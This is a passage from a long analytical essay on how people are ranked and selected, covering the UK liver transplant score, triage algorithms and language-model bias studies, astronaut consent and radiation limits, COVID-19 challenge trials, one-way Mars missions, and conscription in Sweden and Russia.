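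| Ranking rule | 30-year-old | 62-year-old | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need (years without a transplant, out of 5; fewest first) | 3.5 | 1.9 | The 62-year-old |
| Utility (years with a transplant, out of 5; most first) | 4.6 | 4.1 | The 30-year-old |
| Benefit over 5 years | 1.1 | 2.2 | The 62-year-old |
| Benefit over 25 years | 14 | 8 | The 30-year-old |

People who agree that a liver should go to the patient who would benefit most still can't decide who that is until they agree on the period over which to measure the benefit.

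The scheme's designers capped its survival forecasts at five years because they had five years of data. That was a reasonable basis, since a 25-year forecast would depend on data from patients treated decades ago and on treatments not yet invented. But the cap also has a moral effect, because it gives no value to any year of life after the fifth. According to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, a patient group warned through official channels in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the cap would understate how much younger people stood to gain.

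The cap also made *A*(5) nearly the same for most groups, at around 4.5 years, because about 85 per cent of transplant patients are still alive after five years. The order therefore depends almost entirely on *W*(5), and the patient with the least time left comes first. Narayanan and colleagues observe that the scheme, which was meant to take account of life after the transplant, was mostly assessing need. The UK had chosen a benefit rule, but its effect was close to that of the need rule its working group had passed over.

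### Cancer, age and the number of deaths

*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe, Harrison and colleagues, 2023), the first detailed criticism in *The Lancet*, showed that the waiting-list model predicted longer survival for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. Patients with cancer therefore seemed to need a transplant less, and for most of the scheme's first three years they rarely got a liver through the score.

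Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the error arose because the developers fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, and the two groups probably differed in other ways. Each model could look reasonable by itself, and the absurdity appeared only when somebody changed one patient's diagnosis and compared the results.

Some of the same critics looked at age, using the records of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh. Patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49 had equally severe disease, with a median UKELD score of 56 in both groups. The models predicted similar survival after a transplant, about 1,600 days out of a possible 1,826. Without a transplant, they predicted a median of 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger ones, so the older group's median benefit score was nearly twice as high. Some older patients could expect an offer when they were still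 too well to meet the usual minimum for joining the list, whereas many younger ones had to become extremely ill first.

One complaint is that the window is too short, which better data on the waiting list would not fix. The other is that the waiting-list predictions may be wrong, because a patient who gets a liver leaves the list, and nobody finds out how long they would have lived without it. If the sickest patients tended to leave soonest, those still waiting were an unrepresentative group to learn from. This is the selective labels problem again, except that here the missing outcomes are those of the people who were chosen.

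Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant disputed this, saying that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 through other routes. These figures disprove the claim that young patients had no chance, but they don't show that young patients had the same chance as equally ill older ones. Testing that requires comparing patients by severity of illness, as the Edinburgh analysis did.

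Some surgeons and physicians also defended the score. In *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) replied to the critics from Leeds and King's College Hospital. According to a reader's comment on Narayanan's article, they argued that young patients with cancer often have more stable livers, and that an early transplant can go badly for them because the cancer returns. They also pointed to a fall in deaths on the waiting list.

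The best argument for the scheme is the evidence on deaths. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen and colleagues (2024) first tested the rules by simulation, using patients whose records had not been used to build the models. They reallocated the livers by need, by utility and by benefit, then compared the resulting deaths and life-years with the actual outcomes. Mortality on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years.

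The longer record is less clear. In the years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of adults who joined the list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, so at least one group of new patients did no better than before. Survival a year after the transplant has not changed significantly. National sharing replaced regional sharing on the same day the new score took effect, so the before-and-after figures can't separate their effects. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that sharing explains some of the improvement.

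The scheme's defenders can also point out that death rates on the waiting list became about equal across ages once the score had redirected livers from younger to older patients, which is often overlooked in the argument about life-years. People who think everyone on a list should face the same risk of dying on it can call that a success, while those who think a death at 30 is worse than a death at 62 will see it as the problem. The total number of deaths does not settle this disagreement, although a large enough difference in that total would probably persuade most people to accept some unfairness between ages.

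### How the rules changed

A 2020 paper by NHS Blood and Transplant records its monitoring committee's concern about how few offers were reaching patients with liver cancer, but the recalculated models did not come into use until October 2022. In May 2023 the agency also set the score's weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change into the liver scheme. The change affected who appeared on the lists until the agency removed it eight days later.

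Age took longer to address. During a formal review in 2025, seven patient organisations wrote in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) that the agency now had enough data to look beyond five years. They also asked it to count quality of life. One patient, 27 at the time of the transplant, had planned suicide after two years of waiting. That misery would not have affected either survival curve unless it ended in death.

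The review's draft report went well beyond adjusting the window. According to PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile-duct disease that usually appears in early adulthood, it recommended a simpler score based on need, with extra points for patients whom the score would otherwise disadvantage. The report also proposed an appeals process and said that age should no longer count as an unadjusted variable. In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe had co-written the 2023 criticism. The agency's statisticians were still evaluating the changes at about that time.

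A more recent decision about hearts shows that a ranking rule can change without new evidence about anyone's chances of survival. On 2 December 2026, the agency announced that urgently ill children would get suitable hearts from donors aged 16 or over ahead of adults, instead of behind them. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that these children had been waiting up to five times as long as urgently ill adults, and that the agency expects a third more child heart transplants. The change does not increase the number of hearts, so some adults will wait longer.

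If a ranking rule is a moral choice, it seems reasonable to ask the public about it. Participants in the survey *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* thought that urgency, life-years gained, age, quality of life, and past and future drinking should all count. Most rejected a patient's future contribution to society as a criterion, although the patient group of 2015 had given it as one reason to favour the young. Participants were divided over whether to program an AI system with specific objectives or train it on earlier human decisions.

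### Teaching an algorithm a medic's values

Medics treating many casualties at once have to rank them within minutes, knowing far less about them than a transplant centre knows about its patients. They usually start with those who will die without immediate care, which resembles a need rule. But when supplies are short, people who would probably die anyway come last, and armies have sometimes treated the lightly wounded first to get them back into the fight. The US military has experimented with learning triage rules from people.

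In 2022 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched In the Moment, a programme on algorithms for decisions where trusted experts disagree and there is no right answer. It started with triage by small units, and DARPA planned to extend it to mass casualties. Researchers give human decision makers scenarios to measure the attributes behind their choices, such as their willingness to take risks. They then adjust an algorithm to match one person's attributes and calculate how closely its choices in other scenarios fit that profile.

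Matt Turek, who ran the programme at its launch, also described a test of trust. Triage professionals would read records of decisions without knowing whether a person, an adjusted algorithm or an unadjusted one had made them, and then say which decision maker they would delegate to.

In one of the programme's published experiments, *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 triage scenarios around six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion, utilitarianism and "moral desert", the view that blame for an injury should affect who gets help. They described an attribute in a prompt and asked a language model to choose as someone high or low in it would. They repeated the question and tallied the answers as votes, counting answers to the opposite prompt as votes against the chosen option. These prompts could shift the choices of fairly small open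 models towards the requested attribute without further training.

The experiment shows that a model can be steered, but not that it can stand in for a medic. The researchers decided which answers expressed which attribute, and they had only 62 scenarios for six attributes, or about ten each. A real medic may also care about fairness in one situation and follow the protocol in the next.

More scenarios would not remove the problem that respected medics may disagree. If two medics rank the same casualties differently, an algorithm matched to one will save different people than an algorithm matched to the other. Whoever picks the medic therefore picks the ranking rule, perhaps without ever having to write it down. The liver score was hard to understand, but critics could at least find the five-year cap and argue about it.

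A triage algorithm also depends on who is in its data. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on using drone swarms in disasters, warns that people may be left out of the response if visibility to the system comes to determine who is eligible for rescue. The algorithm cannot rank a casualty under a collapsed roof whom no camera has detected.

### Language models choosing between patients

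In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked several prominent language models to choose between pairs of patients and compared their choices with human preferences. The models often weighted patients' characteristics very differently from people. They also expressed indecision less readily than people, and rarely did so even when they could choose to flip a coin. Further training on a small number of human examples often brought the models closer to people in both respects.

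The reluctance to flip a coin seems to me the more important of these results for anyone who would use such a model.

If two patients have equally good claims, any choice between them is arbitrary, and presenting it confidently hides this. A model that always breaks such ties the same way turns an arbitrary choice into a policy. People who are unsure can at least say so or draw lots.

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, tested whether irrelevant facts about patients changed the models' advice. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency-department cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social description, and used doctors' judgements as one baseline. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+,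 and advanced scans more often for patients described as rich. Moving one patient up a queue delays others, so such errors can harm patients whose own cases the model assessed correctly.

Newer models have since replaced the ones used in both experiments, so the particular biases may have changed. Anyone who plans to rank people with a model can still test it the same way, by changing one fact about a person and seeing whether the ranking changes. Critics also used this method to expose the liver score's mistake about cancer.

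### From patients to missions

Much of this applies to choosing people for missions. An air force that ranks pilots by their chance of completing training has chosen an outcome and a time horizon, perhaps because the data were available. But a conscript may want to rank last, unlike patients and volunteer astronauts, who want to be at the top of the list.

The choice of what to count can also reverse the order in which people are selected for a mission. Suppose a commander must send one of two soldiers, both able to do the job. A 25-year-old has a 1 per cent chance of being killed and would otherwise live another 55 years, so the expected loss is 0.55 years of life. A 50-year-old has a 1.5 per cent chance of being killed and would otherwise live another 30, so the expected loss is 0.45 years. A rule that minimises expected deaths sends the younger soldier, while one that minimises expected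 years of life lost sends the older.

Whichever rule the commander uses, its justification will differ from that of a transplant list. A liver goes to a patient for the patient's own good, but a mission is mostly for the good of other people, so the commander can't tell the person ranked first that the ranking was for their benefit. The best candidate may be the person with the most to lose. The commander does have a reason to rank people by ability that a transplant surgeon lacks, because an unfit crew member can kill the rest of the crew, while a liver patient's poor prognosis mainly affects the patient and whoever might have had the organ instead.

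Refusal also works differently in transplant, where a team can turn down a liver and the patient can stay on the list for another. One patient in the UK scheme received 34 offers.

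## What volunteers must know and be free to refuse

Volunteers for dangerous work nearly always have a formal right to refuse, so most of the argument about consent concerns what they lose by refusing and how much they know when they decide. An astronaut who turns down a flight, unlike a patient who turns down a donor liver, may never get another offer. Under rules that NASA published in 2008, an astronaut who refused to take part in research on board could also lose the flight.

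Consent is valid if the person is competent, is free from undue pressure, and understands what will happen, for how long, for what purpose and at what risk. These elements are widely accepted in medicine, research and law, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Health Standards for Long Duration and Exploration Spaceflight* (2014), which NASA requested from the US National Academies. For spaceflight, the Institute added that astronauts must also be told that some dangers are unforeseen and that nobody can give precise odds for many others.

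The Institute preferred "informed decision making" to "informed consent" for astronauts, because "informed consent" suggests an expert explaining risks to a layperson. Astronauts spend years in risk briefings and help to analyse the data. This expertise helps them understand the risks, but it does not relieve the pressure to say yes.

### Agreeing to the danger and agreeing to the score

An organisation needs a volunteer's consent to being scored as well as to the mission, and it can easily treat the two as one. A volunteer who accepts the dangers of a flight to Mars has not also agreed to let an agency put her psychiatric interviews, sleep records and genome into a selection model, keep the result and consult it the next time she applies. Even if she never flies, the scoring can harm her by losing her a job or revealing something about her future health that she didn't want to know. Scoring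 also affects far more people than the dangers of the flight do, since most applicants never fly.

Genetic data may be less useful for selection than they sound. The Institute of Medicine expected that nearly every candidate might eventually be found to have some marker of sensitivity, perhaps to radiation in one person and to bone loss in another. If testing flags everyone, it can't determine who is fit, so someone would have to decide which sensitivities matter most. A genome also contains information about the candidate's parents and siblings, who haven't consented to the testing.

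Removing names gives little protection when the group is small. The Institute pointed out that if a crew includes only two men and NASA later reports two cases of prostate cancer, everyone knows who has it. Anyone asking an astronaut for health data should therefore admit that anonymity may be impossible.

### A trial that infected its volunteers

In 2021, researchers in the UK ran a human challenge trial, deliberately infecting healthy volunteers with the virus that causes COVID-19, and sought consent to screening separately from consent to infection. Imperial College London's *COVID-19 SARS-CoV-2 Screening Protocol* required written consent to screening before staff took a medical history, examined volunteers or ran any tests. Staff also asked for records from each volunteer's family doctor. Volunteers who passed and were still willing then received separate information about the infection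 and could ask questions before deciding whether to continue.

The trial screened volunteers with QCovid, a calculator that estimates a person's risk of hospital admission or death from COVID-19 using facts such as age, weight and existing illnesses. To be eligible, a volunteer needed an estimated risk of at most 1 in 250,000 for death and 1 in 5,000 for hospital admission, though the lead investigator could choose a different threshold on the advice of the trial's safety board. QCovid was therefore a selection model with a published cut-off, whereas NASA's applicants learned less than this about their online assessment.

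A volunteer could easily have misread the figure of 1 in 250,000. The QCovid calculator was designed to estimate the chance that a member of the public would catch the virus and then die of it during about three months of the epidemic. A volunteer who has the virus put in their nose is much more likely to catch it. If one person in 15 caught it during those months, a score of 1 in 250,000 would correspond to about 1 in 17,000 for someone certain to be infected. The published criteria do not include this conversion. The calculator was still a sensible way to find people at low risk, and the other checks probably lowered the danger further.

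Most of those other checks were plain rules. Staff excluded people with asthma or diabetes, current smokers, anyone with a family history of severe COVID-19, and people with a recent history of anxiety who scored above a fairly low threshold on a questionnaire. They also excluded employees of the organisations running the trial and their close relatives, which would have kept out some of the people most exposed to pressure.

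Volunteers for a trial that deliberately exposed people to the COVID-19 virus were told that they might have a fever, a cough, tiredness and changes in taste or smell, according to HIC-Vac, a network of researchers who work on such trials. They were also told that these symptoms would probably be mild and last a week or two, and that there was a 1 per cent risk of long COVID. *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge* (Killingley, Mann, Kalinova and colleagues, 2022) reports that 18 of the 36 people given the virus became infected. None had a serious adverse event, but 15 of the 18 had problems with their sense of smell.

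*Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* found that infected volunteers did slightly worse on cognitive tests than uninfected ones over a year of follow-up, though they did not report noticing it themselves. The researchers could not have told volunteers this in advance, only that a virus barely a year old might have effects no one had yet measured.

A new COVID-19 challenge study received ethical approval in July 2026. It is open to people aged 18 to 50 who have had at least one vaccine dose. Imperial College London's *COVHIC003 Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes serious illness as "extremely rare in healthy, vaccinated people". However, the college's *Ethical and safety considerations* acknowledges that scientists are still investigating the full range of symptoms and diseases the virus can cause.

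### When a mission would break the health standards

An ethics committee must approve a research trial before volunteers can consent to it. The Institute of Medicine proposed a similar order for long spaceflights, which will almost certainly expose crews to more risk than NASA's health standards allow. NASA would first decide whether it could ever fly such missions, then whether a particular mission was acceptable, and only then who should go. Astronauts would consent only at the third stage, so their willingness to go couldn't make an unacceptable mission acceptable.

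The Institute considered whether NASA should permit the extra risk by relaxing its standards for everyone, writing looser ones for long missions, or granting exceptions one mission at a time. It thought it arbitrary to relax an evidence-based standard merely because a mission could not meet it. It also saw no good reason to accept more risk on a long mission than on a short one, especially when nobody could say how much more to accept. That left exceptions, which may expose a crew to the same radiation as a looser standard would, but somebody has to justify each one, and it doesn't automatically apply to the next crew.

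To qualify for an exception to the existing standards, a mission would need exceptional social value, great urgency and widely shared benefits. NASA would have to show that the mission could not meet the standards and that no other approach would do as well. It would also have to minimise harm, keep learning from the flight, run a rigorous consent process that covered the unknowns, and provide health care and monitoring for the rest of the astronauts' lives. Urgency may be the hardest of these to show for a Mars mission, because it could wait until engineers have better shielding.

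Most people in dangerous jobs can walk out if conditions become intolerable, and research volunteers can leave a study, but astronauts cannot withdraw after launch. The Institute argued that people who give up the power to leave, for the public's benefit, are owed lifelong care. Its framework is advisory, but in 2017 Congress authorised NASA to monitor and treat former astronauts for conditions linked to spaceflight.

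### One radiation limit for everyone

For decades NASA let some astronauts receive more radiation than others, based on their age and sex. *Broadening the selection criteria for Astronauts undertaking long–term space travel* (Yasuda and Sihver, 2022) reproduces an older set of career limits in sieverts, a unit that accounts for the harm different kinds of radiation do to the body. A man who first flew at 25 could receive 1.5 sieverts and one who first flew at 55 could receive 4, while the limits for women of the same ages were 1 and 3. These limits were meant to keep every astronaut's added risk of dying from cancer at 3 per cent. NASA later required 95 per cent confidence that the risk was below that level, which lowered the limits but still allowed older men more time in space than young women.

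In 2022 NASA replaced these limits with a single career limit of 600 millisieverts, on the recommendation of the National Academies. The figure is a median estimate of the dose at which a 35-year-old woman's added risk reaches 3 per cent. NASA must also keep every dose as far below the limit as reasonably achievable.

The main reason for the change was equal opportunity. In 2014 the Institute of Medicine had already warned that if NASA kept women off early missions, it would collect less data on them, remain less certain about their risks, and so have a reason to keep excluding them. The Institute cited a 1991 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a battery manufacturer that had barred women who could have children from jobs involving lead. It thought the better answer was to make the workplace safer.

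A common radiation limit doesn't equalise the risk. If cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, the older limits imply that a given dose is four times as dangerous for a woman who first flies at 25 as for a man who first flies at 55. Basing the limit on the median risk estimate is also less cautious than using 95 per cent confidence, because the true risk is about as likely to be above the median as below it. A young woman is now allowed more radiation than under the rule NASA dropped, and some older men are allowed less. Yasuda and Sihver report objections from some researchers that the change could harm crews and violated the principles of radiation protection.

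Yasuda and Sihver would make resistance to radiation one of six qualifications for a long mission, alongside strength, general health, senses, cognition, and knowledge and judgement. Planners would then choose a crew that was collectively strong on all six. This would usefully count older astronauts' experience, but it would also bring age and sex back into selection as part of a score, where they are harder to see than in a table of limits.

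The single limit seems defensible as a rule about whom NASA may ask to fly, if NASA also tells each astronaut her own estimated risk. Two astronauts with the same right to fly can then have good reasons to choose differently. But neither could go to Mars without an exception, because the trip may involve a dose of 1 sievert or more, which is above the limit.

### Should an adult be allowed to accept a one-way mission?

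A one-way mission to Mars would have great difficulty meeting the Institute of Medicine's conditions. A sponsor could send doctors and equipment, but it would have to guarantee care for decades on a planet where a serious illness might be untreatable. That guarantee would depend on future governments or shareholders approving the budgets. The sponsor would also have to explain why the mission couldn't wait until a return journey was possible.

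The case for allowing one-way trips begins with autonomy. *A risky adventure*, an article from the British medical defence organisation MDDUS, argues that astronauts are competent adults and that the question is how they should answer NASA's request, not whether NASA should make it. Air & Space Magazine's *So You Want to Live on Mars?* describes a proposal for one-way trips that would send supplies ahead and let volunteers live off the land. Paul Davies and Dirk Schulze-Makuch, who made the proposal, compare these volunteers to the first white settlers of North America, who left Europe with little expectation of returning. On this view, it is a mistake to call a one-way trip suicide, because it is a form of emigration.

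The comparison with settlers in North America is only partly convincing, because they could breathe the air and take a ship home if they became disillusioned. But the defenders of one-way missions are right that going to Mars and dying there at 80 is not suicide.

Häyry (2026), in *Out There No One Has a Right to Die*, draws on John Stuart Mill to argue against irrevocable journeys. Mill thought a free society should respect people's choices but need not let them sell themselves into slavery, because that choice destroys the liberty it relies on. Häyry applies this to voyages to other stars, from which nobody could return. He finds a Mars mission of a couple of years acceptable, roughly like a long work contract. He doesn't discuss one-way trips to Mars in those terms, but his objection to losing the power to go back would apply to them too.

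Defenders could answer that people often make irrevocable choices, such as donating a kidney, without being considered slaves. Mill objected to slavery because a slave has a master as well as no way out. A settler who depends on one company for air, water and news from home may come close to having a master. Children born in the settlement would be worse off because they would not have been asked to consent to this dependence.

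Another objection, raised in SNF Dialogues' *Moral Frontiers*, is that there may be too much uncertainty for anyone to make a truly informed decision about Mars. Applied strictly, that standard would have ruled out most first voyages, and the Institute of Medicine did not require people to know every risk before accepting it. Still, accepting unknown risks for two years is a much smaller commitment than accepting them for life.

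In 2014 Stanford CIS, a technology and law centre, published an article on whether Mars One, a private venture then recruiting for a one-way trip to Mars, was exploiting people with an overdeveloped sense of adventure. (The venture went bankrupt in 2019 without sending anyone.) A taste for adventure does not make a person incompetent to consent, but a selection model that rewards enthusiasm may favour applicants who have thought least about what they would be giving up. Selectors could guard against this by asking the same people over several years, after long periods of isolation, whether they still want to go, and by making it easy to leave each time.

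It seems wrong to forbid a competent adult to go merely because the trip is one-way, but that doesn't mean a public agency may invite people to go. Under the Institute's conditions, NASA could not offer such a trip today, no matter how many people were ready to accept.

### Passengers who sign a form

The law requires much less for a private passenger on a US spacecraft. Under federal regulations, the operator must describe the known hazards in writing, warn that there are unknown ones, and disclose that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people. It must also report the safety record of that type of vehicle and let the passenger ask questions. Passengers then sign a consent form stating that they understand the risk and are travelling voluntarily. No federal medical standard applies to passengers, although crew members with safety duties need a medical certificate.

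Congress has restricted the Federal Aviation Administration from issuing new rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft during a "learning period", which it extended in 2024 to 1 January 2028. *Astronaut Selection* argues that the delay is justified because there is still little data on how ordinary people cope with spaceflight. Standards borrowed from professional astronauts might exclude many people who could fly safely. Passengers in their 80s and people who have had heart procedures have already flown.

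Relying on consent is a weak safeguard because each passenger can accept only their own risk, and someone who panics or can't get out of a seat quickly may endanger everyone on board. The others can't make a fully informed choice without knowing about that person's health, which is normally private. The review therefore recommends that operators test whether people can carry out emergency procedures, and argues that some risks would make a flight indefensible even if the passenger were willing.

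The federal consent rules for passengers also do not cover scoring. They require an operator to tell its customers about the rocket, but not about any selection model it used to screen them.

### Hidden symptoms and other effects of pressure

Astronauts have a strong reason to keep quiet about their health. Some said in the Institute of Medicine's *Safe Passage* (2001) that "the best you can do is come out even" after seeing a flight surgeon, the doctor responsible for their fitness. They feared that an abnormal test result or even ordinary space sickness could keep them off a later mission. Because NASA did not explain how it chose crews, astronauts who missed a flight could easily blame something they had told a doctor.

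This concealment also undermines the consent of the people who fly next. Suppose 30 of 100 astronauts develop a certain problem in space and only ten report it. A model trained on the reports will estimate the risk at 10 per cent, and NASA will pass that figure on to the next crew in good faith. If astronauts whose places on a crew are insecure conceal more than others, the model will also associate having an insecure place with good health.

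Privacy rules made the shortage of data worse. NASA staff read the federal Privacy Act as forbidding them to share an astronaut's medical information with anyone except the flight surgeon, so the agency left useful data and samples unanalysed. The committee doubted that this reading was correct, and noted that later astronauts might have to undergo tests that earlier data could have made unnecessary.

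The Institute recommended that NASA explain its crew selection and treat health monitoring as part of workplace safety. Astronauts would have to take part in low-risk data collection meant to make spaceflight safer, but could refuse anything invasive, risky or unrelated to spaceflight. In 2014 the Institute suggested an anonymous way to report symptoms. Compulsory monitoring may lead astronauts to hide problems that sensors can't detect, and anonymity is hard to preserve in a crew of four.

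Software that monitors mood could increase the pressure. In *Concerns of Mental Health Amongst the Stars*, Bowers discusses AI systems that would analyse astronauts' voices, logs, sleep and heart rate on the way to Mars and offer support. She warns that astronauts may fear that disclosing anything about their mental health could threaten their next mission, and argues for limits on who can use the data. Without such limits, an astronaut might try to sound cheerful when she wasn't, making her distress harder to detect.

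The right to refuse research has been weak in practice too. In 2001 NASA's policy was that refusing would not affect crew selection, but the handbook containing that policy also allowed managers to remove people who refused and to count the refusal against them for similar missions. The Institute of Medicine concluded that competition for places made the policy almost meaningless. NASA's 2008 rules still allowed both consequences.

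Rank produces similar pressure in armed forces. When a commander asks for volunteers in front of the unit, everyone who stays silent does so before the person who will write their next evaluation. A private answer to somebody outside the chain of command would be freer. (A conscript, who has no general right to refuse, needs other protections.)

Pay also influences people's decisions to volunteer. A later COVID-19 challenge study offered up to £4,470 for time and inconvenience, according to a recruitment notice that SNT Gatchaman (2023) reposted on an online forum. The study involved a quarantine stay and five follow-up visits over a year. Payment doesn't make consent invalid, since firefighters are paid and can still consent to their work. The greater worry is that someone who needs the money will hide a condition that makes infection more dangerous. Checking records from volunteers' doctors,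 as the 2021 trial did, protects such people better than paying them less would.

### What to tell a candidate about the model

Candidates can give meaningful consent to scoring only if they know, before they hand over their data, that a model will use it, which data the model will use and what it predicts. They should also be told what the cut-off is, whose records the model was trained on, and whether a person can override its result. No single law requires organisations to disclose all of this, and any legal right to an explanation is a separate matter.

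A candidate who hears only that a model is 80 per cent accurate may trust its recommendation far too much, as the example of a thousand applicants showed. It would be more useful to tell candidates how many of every 100 people selected turn out to be unsuitable, how many suitable people the model rejects, and how uncertain both figures are for people like them.

Candidates should know who will see the score, how long the organisation will keep it, and whether it can affect later applications. If the data might reveal a serious inherited condition, they should be able to decide in advance whether to be told. They also need to know what happens if they refuse to be scored. An organisation that offers an interview or a conventional test instead can reasonably say that scoring is voluntary. If refusing ends the application, the organisation should say that scoring is a condition of entry.

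How late a person can withdraw depends on whether they want to avoid the danger or leave the research. Astronauts can avoid the danger until launch, and challenge trial volunteers can avoid it until they receive the virus. After that, a volunteer may leave the study but still has to deal with the infection. *Ethical considerations for the age of non-governmental space exploration* describes the same problem for research in orbit, where a person can stop taking part but can't go home at once or escape the long-term effects of the flight. The right to withdraw also means little if one withdrawal would cancel the mission, so planners should train a replacement who can step in as late as the final day.

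Candidates can still withdraw their data after training begins, but doing so achieves less. Before training, an organisation can remove someone's records completely. Afterwards it can delete the records and the score, but the model will normally retain what it learned from them until someone retrains it. Candidates should therefore know the date training will start. They should also be able to withdraw their data without the next selection board finding out.

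## Conscription by questionnaire, registry and lottery

Conscripts cannot withdraw themselves or their data from the selection process. A state with conscription seldom needs everyone who is liable to serve, so it has to choose among them. It can choose by a fixed rule, a model's prediction, chance or an official's judgement. Sweden, Russia, the United States and Germany combine these methods in different ways, but none is publicly known to use a machine-learned model to select conscripts. Their software mostly keeps lists and sends letters, and in Russia it also triggers penalties.

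### Sweden: a questionnaire for every 18-year-old

In Sweden, young people must answer an online questionnaire about their health, physical condition and attitude to service in the year they turn 18. *Mustering & conscription*, a brochure from the conscription agency, Pliktverket, for those who turned 18 in 2025, sets a two-week deadline. The agency can fine people who don't reply, and lying is an offence. In 2026 it sent out about 111,500 questionnaires and 97.5 per cent of the recipients replied, according to Nordic Defence Sector, a news site. The agency is calling about 30,000 of them for testing, known as mustering, and expects about 10,000 to begin basic training in 2027 and 2028.

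The questionnaire rules out most people. In 2024, 64 per cent of nearly 107,000 respondents gave a disqualifying answer, often by reporting depression or anxiety. The figures come from Riksdagen's *Rekryteringsbas för värnplikt* (2024), a written question to the defence minister from Björn Söder, a Sweden Democrat MP. Söder thought many young people did not take their duty seriously, and he wanted them to show medical certificates. But the agency had compared the answers with national health data and found that respondents seemed largely honest.

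The questionnaire also changes the balance of men and women left to choose from. 73 per cent of women reported an obstacle, compared with 55 per cent of men. If equal numbers of men and women replied, men would make up about five in eight of those still available, even before any physical tests.

It is unclear how much of this sorting is automated. The agency uses the answers to assess who must attend, but its brochure does not explain whether a person reads them. The agency sends login details in January and the first notices in March, so staff have only weeks to process more than 100,000 replies. Software therefore probably does at least the first sort. But a program that only removes everyone who reports a certain diagnosis would not be a selection model.

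The agency's method of choosing among people with no obstacle is harder to establish. If the proportion from 2024 held in 2026, about 39,000 people were available for the 30,000 places at mustering, so only about a quarter of them did not have to take the tests. According to the brochure, a person's attitude does not determine whether the agency calls them. The agency called one 17-year-old described in Söder's question even though he had given his motivation the lowest possible mark and listed allergies and an old snowboarding injury.

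A few years earlier, the agency had described motivation as more important. In response to a complaint made in 2021, it explained that as the armed forces grew, it had to call more people who were not keen to serve. It wanted to distinguish degrees of motivation so that it could call as few unmotivated people as possible. It had therefore added questions on whether it was important for Sweden to have a defence, and whether it was good to have conscription so that Swedes could defend the country and each other. People had to answer both.

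JO's *Frågan om totalförsvarspliktiga i strid med regeringsformen* (2022), a decision by the chief parliamentary ombudsman, Erik Nymansson, found that these two questions had forced people to reveal their political views. Sweden's constitution forbids public bodies from forcing people to do so, and ordinary legislation can't create an exception for Swedish citizens. The agency had argued that the answers were too general to show anyone's political outlook, and that it only wanted to measure motivation. Nymansson concluded that an "outlook" in the constitution meant little more than an opinion on a political matter, and that the agency's purpose made no difference. He also doubted that conscription law allowed the questions, since it lets the agency demand facts about "personal circumstances", which don't normally include opinions. He did not formally criticise the agency, partly because the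 law had been unclear and partly because the agency had already dropped both questions. He did not object to a third question, which asked whether people felt positive about doing the training.

The two unlawful questions may have predicted motivation quite well. The ruling therefore limits what a selection model could use, even when more inputs would make it more accurate. That limit would be harder to enforce against a model that could infer political views from answers about other things.

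At mustering, selection depends on tests and officials. Over one or two days, people take physical and other tests and meet a nurse, a doctor and a psychologist. Anyone who fails a stage goes home. The agency picks those with the best physical, psychological and medical results, so this last step is much like a ranking by score. People who pass but are not picked go into a reserve that the government can activate.

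Wrongly selecting someone at the questionnaire stage does fairly little harm, because a doctor will see the person before training starts. The agency normally does not reconsider people it has wrongly rejected, although adults it has not called can apply to be tested.

### Russia: a summons that nobody has to open

Russia requires men aged 18 to 30 to serve one year in the military. The European Union's asylum agency (EUAA) reports that the government decided to conscript 295,000 men in 2025, the most in nine years. Under the law described in The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Law Moving Russia to Year-Round Military Draft* (2025), medical examinations and draft boards have run all year since January 2026. The army still sends conscripts to their units only from April to mid-July and from October to December.

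The summons is now largely automatic. Software generates it, the local military commissar signs it electronically, and it goes into a national registry, according to a lawyer's account in Klerk.ru's *Ограничения за неявку по повестке*. Whether or not the man has read it, the summons counts as served as soon as it appears in the registry if he has an account there, and after seven days if he doesn't. mv.legal's *Russia amends law on military service*, a law firm's summary of the 2023 reform, already lists the seven-day rule alongside registered post and delivery through the state services portal. The date on the summons must fall within 30 days of its entry in the registry, according to 5-tv.ru's *С 1 октября в России стартует осенний призыв* (2026).

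Suppose the registry publishes a summons on 1 October, telling a man without an account to report on 20 October. His ban on leaving Russia starts the day the summons is published, a week before it legally counts as delivered. If he fails to report without a good reason, the other restrictions start on 9 November, 20 days after the missed date. They bar him from driving, registering a vehicle, completing a property transfer, taking out a loan, or registering as a sole trader or self-employed taxpayer. He may also be fined up to 30,000 roubles, ten times the maximum before October 2023, according to Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as nonsense* (2026).

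In March 2026 the Movement of Conscientious Objectors, a rights group, made public the first documented package of these restrictions, imposed on a man in Kaliningrad. In November 2025 he had ignored an electronic summons asking him only to "clarify data". Twenty days after the appointed date, the registry automatically produced a decision imposing five of the six measures, all except the ban on loans. Meduza's *В России начали накладывать «пакетные» ограничения на призывников через реестр повесток* reports that the group had previously seen only travel bans. The group did not assume that the measures worked, since the tax office, the property registry and the traffic police would each have to act on the entry, and the registry had no working link to private banks.

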